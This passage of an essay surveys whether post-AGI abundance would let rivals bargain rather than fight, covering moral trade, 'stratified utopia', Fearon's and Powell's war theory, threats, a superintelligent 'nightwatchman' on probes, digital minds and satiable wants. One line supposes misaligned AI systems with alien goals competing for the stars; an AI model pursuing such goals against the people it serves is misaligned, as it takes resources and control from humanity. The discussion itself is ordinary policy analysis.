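Hybrids can also help groups with unequal resources. If L controlled 85% of the resources, it would refuse to turn everything into an 80% hybrid. But if the groups used half of the resources for the hybrid and half for L's own project, L would get 90% instead of 85%, and M would get 40% instead of 15%. Some mixture of this kind benefits both groups whenever the hybrid is more than 50% efficient for each.

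Groups that oppose each other's projects have even more to gain. If L counts each unit of M's project as cancelling a unit of its own, and M does the same, an equal split is worth nothing to either, so any hybrid that both value at all is an improvement. Rebecca and Christopher are in this position, and Oxfam is their hybrid good.

The difficult question is how efficient hybrids could be. Forethought thinks that two linear views will usually gain little from trade, because the most efficient way to realise each is likely to be very particular. People with different moral views agree today that health is good, partly because health helps with almost any aim. As technology gets better at serving narrow aims, their ideals may grow less alike. Suppose that producing pure bliss came to take a thousandth of the resources it once did, and producing a mixture of bliss and wisdom only a hundredth.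 A hybrid that used to be 80% as efficient as pure bliss would now be 8% as efficient, and L would rather have half of the resources to itself. Technical progress could therefore increase the total resources while giving linear groups less reason to trade.

People whose views look similar may have especially little to offer each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods and agree that nobody can properly worship both. Claudia, who cares most about the environment, has less in common with Annie than Bob does, but she and Annie can probably do more for each other than Annie and Bob can. Pelc argues that a vegetarian and a campaigner for open-source software can trade easily because neither has strong feelings about the other's cause, but that such pairs become rare when polarisation aligns every issue with party politics.

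If trade between linear views adds little, how much the holders of each view achieve depends mainly on how much they control at the start. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population, which would give them a stronger starting position than you would expect from their share of the whole population.

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that competitors with different values may also each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting for full control. Linear groups such as L and M, which are indifferent to risk, gain from this only if the fight would be wasteful or a good hybrid is available. A group with diminishing returns has more reason to compromise, and to do so before anyone knows who will end up stronger, because the eventual winner would see no point in sharing.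 Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes more generally that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty, so people would have to make them before they had time to reflect seriously on their values.

### "Stratified utopia"

*Stratified Utopia* (2025), an online essay, develops the idea of dividing the universe by what different values need. It calls human-scale values, such as wanting to party at weekends or raise children, "mundane", and values such as maximising total wellbeing "exotic". One person can hold both kinds, and the essay pairs each kind with the resources that suit it.

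| | Mundane values | Exotic values |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | A limited amount is enough | More is always better |
| Time | The near future matters most | All times matter equally |
| Form | Physical places and bodies | Simulated worlds are just as good |
| Resources they want | Earth and its surroundings, soon | Distant galaxies and the far future |

The result would be a set of shells around the Earth. Life in the innermost shell would resemble ours, but without extreme poverty or factory farming, and shells further out would serve increasingly strange aims. The author estimates that 1% of the cosmos is 99% as good as all of it for mundane values, and that the remaining 99% is 99% as good for exotic ones.

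A footnote gives a bargaining example. Let x and y be the shares of nearby and distant resources that go to exotic values. Mundane utility is 100(1 − x) + (1 − y), and exotic utility is x + 100y. If each side starts with half of both kinds of resources, each has a utility of 50.5. If they then trade so that the mundane side has everything nearby and the exotic side has everything distant, each has a utility of 100.

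Here the two sides gain equally, whereas H gained nothing. The mundane side gains because the equal split gave it only half of the Earth, and the trade gives it the other half. If it had started with the whole Earth and half of the distant galaxies, its utility would have been 100.5. The same trade would then have lowered its utility by 0.5 and raised the exotic side's from 50 to 100. So the starting point determines whether people with modest values benefit at all.

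The author thinks stratified utopia has a likelihood of about 5%, based on rough probabilities for four premises:

- **Efficient allocation (75%):** resources go to the values that care about them most.
- **Value composition (50%):** mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division takes place.
- **Resource compatibility (45%):** they still want different resources at that time.
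- **Persistence (30%):** the division lasts.

The four probabilities multiply to 5%, but the author rightly calls this calculation naive. Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises hold. If the four premises tended to hold or fail together, the probability that all four hold could be as high as 30%, the lowest of the four figures.

The author thinks efficient allocation is the most likely outcome because many routes lead to it, including markets, negotiations, and an autocrat who held both kinds of value. The author even includes war, because each side would fight hardest for what it most wanted. The claim about war is hard to believe, since a side strong enough to win the distant galaxies might well be able to take the Earth too. One commenter expects a war to end with the winner keeping everything.

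Value composition would fail if one set of values became dominant, or if misaligned AI systems with alien goals were competing for the stars. Exotic values also vary, so the holders of many different linear views would have to share the outer shells. If Forethought is right, they would have little to offer one another.

The weakest premise is that the division would last. The author hopes that binding agreements, or weapons that favour the defender, could preserve it, but concedes that agreements made now might not bind whoever exists in the far future. The author also proposes "firewalls" to stop information from the outer shells reaching the inner ones, partly so that exotic systems could not use arguments or offers to change what people near Earth want. People in the inner shells would then not know about the rest of the arrangement, so it would be hard to say that they had agreed to it.

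Another objection from the comments is that some people's ideal worlds exclude each other. One person may see horrific suffering in wild nature, while another would find it torture to live in an environment managed completely by AI. The author replies that people who worry that much about suffering in nature usually care about quantity, so distant galaxies would matter far more to them than the Earth. But the author admits that contested holy places are a problem. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple never rose on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque made way for it. Both values are mundane in the essay's sense and both depend on the same site, so a larger share of the galaxies would not make up for losing it.

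## Would rivals reach such a settlement and keep it?

Rivals who expect great abundance will often have a deal available that leaves both better off than a fight. The same is true of rivals who expect no growth, and they still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tries to explain why.

In his example, two people have to agree on how to split $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Such deals exist whenever fighting is costly, the prize is divisible and neither side enjoys gambling. The fact that both sides expected to gain from a war therefore doesn't explain why they fought, because both could have gained more by splitting the prize according to their chances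 of winning, without fighting.

Growth can widen or narrow the range of acceptable splits. If the prize rises to $100,000 and a fight still costs each side $20, each expects $49,980 from fighting, and the range shrinks from 40% of the money to 0.04%. If losses from fighting grow in proportion to the prize, the range stays at 40%. Drexler has in mind a fight that would forfeit nearly all the growth, which makes the range very wide. Diminishing returns widen it further, because they make a gamble less attractive. But the two people already had acceptable splits when the prize was $100, so a lack of them is probably not why they would fight.

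Fearon considers three explanations: each side has private information it can't credibly share, the parties can't commit to keeping a deal, or they are fighting over something they can't divide. He finds the last much less convincing than the other two.

### Private information

If two rivals are each sure they would win, a fight is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that rational rivals with the same evidence should agree about the odds, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as how good its army is. They can't solve this just by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

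A state may also be unable to prove its strength without helping the enemy. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, most Russian leaders badly underrated the Japanese army. They would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had just said its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon also models a state that must make a final demand without knowing how much a war would hurt its opponent. If a war would hurt the state itself little enough, its best demand carries some risk of war, and letting the opponent speak first doesn't reduce that risk.

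Abundance can help rivals settle, because a state with more to lose from a fight has a reason to make safer offers. But each side still has to judge how strong the other is, which may be especially hard with AI.

Better information doesn't always bring peace either. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain and France made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because they didn't know how much he wanted. As Britain learned that he wanted more than it was willing to give, it became more willing to fight. Powell also notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After that long, the two sides usually understood each other's strength and resolve quite well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why they kept fighting.

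### Expecting to become weaker

Two states can agree about everything, including their chances in a war, and still fight because one of them is getting stronger. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce that promise. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. A stronger Russia could have pushed its interests in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise to hold back.

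A simplified version of Powell's model shows how this works. A and B will divide 100,000 sacks of grain next year, and both have linear utility. B would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but A is growing stronger, and next year B's chance will be only 20%. A war in either year destroys 20% of the grain and gives the rest to the winner.

- If B fights today, it can expect 0.6 × 80,000 = 48,000 sacks.
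- Next year, A could expect 0.8 × 80,000 = 64,000 sacks from a war, so it won't settle for less.
- If B waits, it can therefore get at most 36,000 sacks.

Both A and B would prefer a deal that gave B 55,000 sacks and A 45,000 to a war today, from which A can expect only 32,000. But A would break that deal next year, so B attacks today.

B attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d ÷ (1 − d), where d is the fraction a war would destroy.

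| Share of the total that a war destroys | Fall in B's chance of winning that makes B attack |
|---|---|
| 5% | more than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 20% | more than 25 points |
| 33% | more than 50 points |
| 50% or more | no fall is large enough |

B attacks under the same conditions whether the total is 100 sacks or 100 million. As in Drexler's model, B's choice depends heavily on how much a fight would destroy. B would be most tempted by a quick strike that left most of the wealth intact, such as one that disabled the computers about to give A its lead.

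With diminishing returns, abundance has the more useful effect of leaving a rival little to gain by breaking a deal. Suppose A and B have the log utility of Drexler's model, each starts with 50 sacks, and the loser of a war keeps those 50. B now needs only about 4,200 of the 100,000 sacks next year to do as well as it would by fighting today. But A, once stronger, could push B down to about 220 sacks before B would rather fight, so B may still attack today. However, A would gain only 0.04 in utility by breaking a promise of 4,200 sacks, because it would have more than 95,000 either way. Even a mild penalty might therefore be enough to make A keep its promise. This seems to me a better argument for abundance than the claim that it makes rivals want a deal, since they usually want one already.

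The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to AI and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. That is plausible, because the growth Drexler expects would rarely reach every country at the same speed. A state that automated its research a year before its rival could go from equal to dominant within that year.

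Sometimes a settlement changes the balance of power between the parties. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the improved position to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Computer chips and power stations could cause the same problem, since whoever receives them in a settlement is then better placed to demand new terms.

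Powell adds that a war can benefit a country's leaders even when it harms the country. If winning a war makes a ruling faction more likely to stay in power, the faction may prefer a large share of a smaller total to the risk of losing office in a richer country. Growth doesn't remove this motive as long as whoever governs decides who gets the proceeds.

### Goods that nobody can divide

Some goods, such as a throne, can't be divided between rivals. A dispute over who should be king of Spain led to the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and Fearon remarks that probably nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. He still doubts that indivisible goods explain many wars, because states can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

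Powell goes further and argues that this is a commitment problem. If A would have a 60% chance of winning the throne in a war, both sides would do better with a lottery that gave A the same chance and destroyed nothing. They don't agree to one because the loser could then go to war anyway. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* likewise calls a lottery the standard answer when two groups claim the same holy site, but notes that nobody has specified how to set one up and enforce it. Abundance lets the winner offer the loser more compensation, but that helps only if the loser is willing to accept it.

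### Evidence from Colombia

Growth might also reduce violence by giving people better things to do than fight. Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, tested this with data from Colombia's civil war. They compared how violence changed across more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005 when world prices changed for the goods each one produced. Since those prices depend largely on events elsewhere, the comparison helps to separate the effect of income on fighting from the effect of fighting on income.

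The price of coffee fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. Relative to other places, the average coffee-growing municipality then had 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more attacks by paramilitaries (private right-wing armies), 22% more clashes and 14% more war deaths. Wages and working hours fell too, so people gave up less income by joining an armed group. Satellite images showed no switch from coffee to coca, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the drug trade brought the violence.

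Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an additional 14% in the average oil-producing municipality. Oil creates few jobs but a lot of revenue that armed groups can seize. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas (2008) describe paramilitaries drilling into pipelines to steal oil, and six mayors in oil towns who gave one group control of more than half their budgets. The pattern extends to other goods. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more.

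Wealth from AGI might resemble oil more than coffee. Coffee reduced violence by raising the value of people's labour, which would stop working if machines did nearly all the labour and perhaps the fighting as well. The new wealth would come from data centres, robots and mines, and its effect on peace would depend partly on how easily someone could seize them. Colombia's armed groups are very different from nuclear powers, so the percentages don't carry over, but it probably still matters whether others can take the wealth.

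### Do people believe that everyone can gain?

Drexler's argument works only on people who think one side can gain without the other losing. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about the opposite belief, that one person's or group's gains tend to come at the expense of others. People who held this belief more strongly were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, but also tighter limits on immigration, so it doesn't fit neatly with either the left or the right.

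Zero-sum thinking was related to family history over four generations, including how far people had risen above their parents' position and whether their ancestors had been enslaved. It was more common among younger Americans than older ones. According to the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), the researchers attribute this age gap to differences in economic growth during childhood, not to age itself.

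If they are right, fast growth could eventually make people more open to deals from which everyone gains. But the people who negotiate a settlement before the abundance arrives will have grown up with ordinary growth or less, and may find the promise of a thousandfold increase hard to believe. The survey also can't show that growth would change minds if most people lost their jobs and saw others get rich. It measures associations among Americans, and offers little evidence about how leaders decide on war.

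### Threats

A party can also use bargaining to make others worse off. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he agrees or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

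If Bob pays, both of them prefer the result to Alice carrying out her threat, so the payment looks like a Pareto improvement over that outcome. Alice has gained by making the alternative to a deal worse for Bob. Abundance doesn't obviously protect him, because it gives Alice more resources to create what he hates. If Bob is rich and has few other uses for his money, he may also be an attractive target.

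Alice would rather not carry out the threat, since that costs her something and gets her nothing. She might still do it if she had misjudged how much Bob would tolerate, or if she had bound herself in advance to make the threat believable. Even a few such cases could matter a great deal. Suppose 99% of all resources go to things Bob values and 1% to executed threats:

- If a unit of resources does as much harm in a threat as it does good elsewhere, the total is 99 − 1 = 98.
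- If it does 50 times as much harm, the total is 99 − 50 = 49.
- If it does 100 times as much harm, the total is 99 − 100 = −1.

Forethought thinks such ratios could arise because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, or because some terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them. The problem also applies to satiable values, since someone might need only a small share of the universe to achieve all the good they want and still care about every act of cruelty in the rest of it. If a view counts goods and bads separately, with an equal limit on each, a rich future in which threats are carried out may reach both limits and so have a net value of zero.

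Scrupulous people could lose out even if nobody carried out a threat, since they might give in to extortion without practising it themselves. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if that requires major sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would be stable. It says it hasn't studied the issue in depth. Little public research exists, partly because writing about threats could encourage them.

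### The last scramble

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists several conditions for abundance to lead to cooperation, besides the diminishing returns that Drexler assumes. Power must remain spread enough that nobody can impose an outcome alone. Attacking people who cooperate must leave the attacker worse off. Forecasts of growth must be credible enough to affect decisions now, and the tools for making and enforcing deals must work before anyone gains a decisive advantage.

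The essay's main criticism is that most positive visions describe a stable end state and skip the period before it. The "last scramble" for position could happen during that period, while AI is improving quickly, the institutions for cooperation are incomplete, and it is still undecided who will hold power.

Fearon and Powell's work helps explain why this could be so dangerous. Power would be shifting fastest while nobody could yet enforce a promise about the future. The prospect of a settlement could even encourage the scramble. If the parties expect to divide the future according to their strength when they sign, each has a reason to get stronger first, by buying up chips, stealing a rival's research or taking control of a government. Many of these moves fall well short of war and risk little of the growth, so the high thresholds in Drexler's model would not deter them. And if the winners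 use their lead to entrench themselves, later growth need not help anyone else catch up.

### Making deals easier to strike and to keep

Easier negotiation helps with private information only if each side can also verify what the other tells it. Optimists expect AI to make deals much easier to find and negotiate, but difficulty in negotiating did not cause the war between Russia and Japan. An AI inspector that both sides trusted might have confirmed the quality of Japan's army without revealing its plans, much as Drexler hopes to do with structured transparency.

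The unbreakable contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligence would address the commitment problem more directly. In the grain example, A could bind itself today to leave B 55,000 sacks next year, so B would have no reason to attack. Both states would have to trust the system that enforces the contract, and the system would have to be ready before the balance of power shifted. It would also have to be stronger than A will be next year, so whoever controlled it would be very powerful.

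Technology that favours defence would help even without contracts. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 60% in the $100 example, each side can expect $40 from a surprise attack, and the range of deals that both would keep shrinks from $30–$70 to $40–$60. At 70%, the range disappears. If attackers instead win only 30% of the time, it widens to $10–$90. Fearon compares the dangerous case to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate. But he doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own, since Europe's leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons before July 1914.

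Defence also has to be affordable. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Abundance could make defence easier to afford if a fixed amount were enough, but if each side had to match the other's spending, the cost could grow with the economy.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

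Keeping a settlement would be harder still once people had spread to other stars. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the space governance supplement to *AI 2040*. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules at its destination. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

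Punishing offenders afterwards would not work between galaxies. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each would prefer to let someone else spend the resources to respond. Distance would also make trade harder. Suppose Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend resources on producing pure pleasure if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, runs digital copies of Earl. Earl can't easily tell which programs Andy's computers are running. If Andy cheats, the news will take about two million years to reach Earl, who will have kept his side of the deal all that time.

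Strong defences would protect each star system from conquest but leave other dangers. Settlers might waste enormous resources racing to claim new stars. One civilisation might create suffering on an astronomical scale that its neighbours could not stop. If physics allows it, a single reckless group might trigger a process that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything in its path.

The nightwatchman would therefore stay more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, block forbidden projects and put a copy of itself on every probe that leaves. People could also ask it to enforce their contracts, and it might collect taxes for shared projects. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. A ban on astronomical suffering would also rule out some of the worst threats, at least those an extortioner would carry out inside a colony.

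Forethought admits that the plan has serious drawbacks. It locks in a set of rules, which could block moral progress if they were too broad or too hard to change, and could fail if they were too narrow or too easy to change. Because every colony would depend on the same kind of nightwatchman, one shared flaw could endanger all of them. Using several designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one was faulty, and one rogue colony might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The surveillance the plan requires would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried galaxies out of each other's reach, although nothing would then prevent a colony from creating suffering within its own galaxy.

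The authors would probably oppose their own plan if nobody could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the agreed rules. They also think people may need to delay the first probes to choose those rules carefully. Rival powers on Earth would thus have to agree on the rules, and hold back their probes while they did so, before any nightwatchman existed to enforce the agreement.

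## Which values can be satisfied cheaply, and which always want more?

Even if rivals reach a settlement and keep to it, some may get nearly everything they want and others very little. Much depends on how many resources each party needs before its values are mostly satisfied. Optimists often assume that a rich enough world could satisfy most values while taking almost nothing from anyone else, and the arithmetic supports this for some values.

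### A small share of a vast economy

Bostrom and colleagues call this prospect a cornucopia. Their main example is the income of $40,000 a year for everyone, which would cost 5% of world output once output has doubled about six times. They think the case for it would be stronger than the case for a basic income today, which would pay less, take a larger share of output and discourage people from doing work the economy still needs. They add that 5% is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give to charity.

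Bostrom and colleagues also imagine a state so rich that sending 0.1% of its output abroad would give everyone in the world an excellent life. If such a life costs $40,000 a year, the state's economy would have to be more than 2,000 times the size of the whole world's in 2017. They suggest that in that case it might hardly matter whether the state gave 0.1%, 1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. A coin toss between giving 10% and giving nothing would give far more on average than a guaranteed 0.1%, but it leaves an even chance that the poor get nothing. They therefore care most about guaranteeing a small minimum of generosity, which they call "epsilon-magnanimity" after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

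Another example is a social planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only a little about animals. The planner allows factory farming while people are poor, because it makes meat cheaper, and discourages it once they are rich. Suppose a ban would cost each person $500 a year, and people have log utility. The ban would lower the utility of a person with income Y by about 500/Y. A planner who values the ban at 0.05 would introduce it when incomes reached about $10,000. One who cared a thousandth as much would introduce it at about $10 million. Weak concern for animals delays the ban but doesn't prevent it, whereas a planner with no concern for them would never introduce it.

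The calculation works because the ban always costs $500. If its cost rose in step with income, growth would never change the planner's mind. Growth might also do little to win over people who see eating farmed meat as part of their way of life, although good meat substitutes could remove the conflict. Bostrom and colleagues limit their argument to values that have some support, face no direct opposition and lose out today only because of cost. They suggest that a small share of resources could also pay for community projects, ethical ideals and help for wild animals. But helping wild animals probably doesn't meet their condition of no direct opposition, since some people want wild nature left alone.

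### Sharing with digital minds

A guaranteed income for everyone stays cheap only if the population grows more slowly than the economy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen if people created conscious AI systems whose interests mattered morally. Software is easy to copy, so such minds could multiply far faster than humans. If they had the same right to a basic income as humans, a budget that paid 7.6 billion humans $40,000 each would pay only $20,000 each once there was one digital mind per human. With a thousand per human, which takes about ten doublings, it would pay $40, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not a human.

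Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might qualify because it needs less energy, thinks thousands of times faster, or can feel more pleasure than a human brain allows. In their example, if the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as many months of life. Someone who wanted as much wellbeing as possible would give these minds everything, even if humanity died out as a result.

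"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies for dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries, which are beings that get far more well-being from resources than humans do. Policy A gives everything to humans, policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. To a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. The paper suggests that C may also be more than 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because total resources would be so large.

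How good C is for humans depends on how large the total is and how fast their returns diminish. The table applies the log and bounded utility functions from Drexler's model to the power supplies listed earlier. It counts humanity's present power use as 1 and assumes the human population stays the same.

| Total power to divide | Humans' 0.01%, as a multiple of present use | Value of C as a share of A, log utility | Value of C as a share of A, bounded utility |
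|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7 | 5% | 40% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3 × 10^9 | 70% | almost 100% |
| All starlight in the Milky Way | 3 × 10^20 | 84% | almost 100% |
| All starlight in the reachable region | 3 × 10^29 | 88% | almost 100% |

With log utility, C never reaches 90%, even if the parties divide everything humanity could ever reach. The estimate of more than 90% is reasonable for people whose utility levels off faster than log utility does. The estimate also assumes expansion into space, since 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth would barely improve on what humans have now.

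Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is to stop humans and digital minds from trampling each other later. Digital minds would soon be a huge majority of voters and could change the property rules. One remedy is to limit copying. They ask how we would treat people who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and conclude that we would probably make them set aside money for each child or give them a quota. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the paper seems to confuse one mind that benefits enormously with many minds that together benefit a lot. The distinction matters here because limits on copying would contain only the claims that come from the number of minds.

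Another remedy is to design most digital minds to support the deal. They would then judge themselves better off under it, so it would count as a Pareto improvement, but only because one party had chosen the other's preferences. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing minds this way may be wrong in itself. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and might as well choose ones with good consequences.

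### How much do people say they want?

Economics textbooks commonly state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Participants chose among eight imaginary lotteries, with prizes rising tenfold from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* that every lottery had the same odds, so that people would think only about the amount and not about the work or risk of getting it.

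In 86% of the countries, a majority chose $10 million or less. In India and Russia, a majority chose $1 million or less. The share who chose the top prize of $100 billion ranged from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia, and was 32% in the United States. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that answers peaked between $1 million and $10 million, few chose $1 billion, and many chose $100 billion. This suggests two fairly distinct groups, one with a sum in mind and one that wanted as much as possible.

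The people who wanted as much as possible tended to be younger, live in cities and value power and success. They were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, though most planned to spend it on themselves. Their answers about values showed no greater concern for other people.

Many people turned down $100 billion at the same odds as $1 million, even though anyone who cared at all about disease or poverty could have taken the top prize and given nearly all of it away. Most participants probably answered the question as asked, about their own lives, so the study is much better evidence about self-interested wants than about moral ones. The prizes were also imaginary, and people who have never had $10 million may be bad at predicting what they would want next.

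The answers also assume a normal lifespan. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* repeats the study's calculation that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. At that rate, a million years would cost $25 billion. Interest would greatly reduce the sum needed, since $500,000 earning a real return of 5% a year would pay $25,000 a year forever. But such returns depend on growth, which has physical limits. Once growth stopped, each extra century of life would use up more of a fixed stock of resources.

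*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) followed this up with data collected from 11,865 Americans over 16 years. About a third had no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. The economist Richard Easterlin had used the same data to argue that people always want about two more goods than they have. Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that Easterlin relied on narrow subsets of the data and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income, even though participants had reported their incomes.

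However, both analyses used a list of only ten goods, such as a second car or a holiday home. Someone who already owned all ten could not report wanting more, so rich people would seem to have fewer unmet wants even if they wanted a yacht. Bain acknowledges the problem and points to more general questions in the survey, where only about half of people said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. Those answers are better evidence, but the proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so what satisfies people may change over time.

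Happiness may have a similar limit. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a study of 13,000 people in 49 countries, only about 15% of whom said their ideal was to be as happy as possible. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

People may say a certain income would be enough and still feel better off with more. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found that wellbeing rises roughly with the logarithm of income, both between and within countries, with no sign of levelling off. If that pattern continued, the step from 0.1% to 1% in the foreign aid example would matter a lot. Suppose giving 0.1% raises a poor person's income from $2,000 to $40,000. That adds ln(20), or 3.0, to the logarithm of their income. Giving 1% instead would raise their income to $400,000 and add another ln(10), or 2.3.

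Taken together, the surveys make it plausible that many people's wants for their own lives are satiable, or close to it. But a large minority seem to want as much as they can get, and a deal designed for the majority would not satisfy them.

### What people buy when they have everything else

People with modest personal wants may come to want enormous amounts of something else. Suppose a woman gets log utility from spending on herself, and each dollar she spends on planting forest adds 1/100,000 to her utility, however much forest there is. She spends her first $100,000 a year on herself, because up to that point another dollar on herself adds more than 1/100,000, and she spends the rest on forest. The last column shows the same person if she cared a thousandth as much about forest.

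| Annual income | Share spent on forest | Share if she cared a thousandth as much |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 0% |
| $10 million | 99% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99.99% | 90% |
| $100 billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

This is why Forethought expects most of the universe's resources to go to whichever preferences saturate most slowly, if people decide deliberately how to use them. Nearly the whole budget can end up going to a weak preference. The table would be the same if, instead of forest, she wanted more years of life, thousands of blissful copies of herself, galaxies to collect, or shrines to herself.

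Forethought looks for signs of a shift towards altruism among today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence against a strong shift, since some of them may be planning to give more later and the 5% return is an assumption. But billionaires already have far more than most of Bain and Bongiorno's participants said they would need.

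Whether 6% is too little depends on what it has to pay for. If a few owners received nearly all the output of an automated economy and gave 6% of it to everyone else as cash, that would more than cover the income in the cornucopia example, though actual philanthropy also goes to universities and museums. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, 6% would be terrible, because 94% of what they care about would be lost.

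### Bounded and unbounded views

Moral views differ in a similar way. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), divides them into unbounded and bounded views. On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good the world can be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that on the most plausible unbounded views, value grows roughly in proportion to resources. On a bounded view, the value of a world can approach a ceiling but never pass it.

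They illustrate this with a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours within the solar system but without its worst flaws. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve scores 1, they give this utopia 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Even 0.0001 is generous, since they calculate that an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best achievable future on a linear view. On that view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find that absurd, which is one reason to think value has a ceiling.

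Compromise is easy for someone whose values can be satisfied with a few star systems, because they lose almost nothing by giving up the remaining galaxies. Someone whose values are linear in resources loses something with every galaxy they give up, and hybrid goods are unlikely to make up for much of that loss.

A view with a ceiling, however, is easy to satisfy only if the ceiling is fairly low and applies to the difference that humanity makes. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain many alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve is almost a straight line, so the view behaves like a linear one.

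How the view counts bad things also matters. Suppose, as in the discussion of threats, it gives good and bad things separate limits, here +1 and −1, and one star system of good things gets halfway to +1. By symmetry, one star system of bad things gets halfway to −1. If a single system were full of suffering, humanity could then fill 10^22 others with good lives and still score only about 0.5.

A view could instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. It would then allow for some suffering. Oddly, though, if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out several million galaxies of happiness, adding one small utopia around one star would turn a future as worthless as extinction into a mostly great one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the views that are easy to satisfy are a small and not very plausible group. Their argument is about which moral views could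 be correct, but a settlement has to deal with the values people actually hold. Plenty of people might be content with a good life on Earth even if philosophers could find a flaw in their view.

### What does "99% satisfied" mean?

People could accuse a deal like policy C of favouring either side. The humans get nearly everything they want but only 0.01% of the resources, and the rest goes to others. The same was true in the earlier example of moral trade, where one group needed only 1% of the universe.

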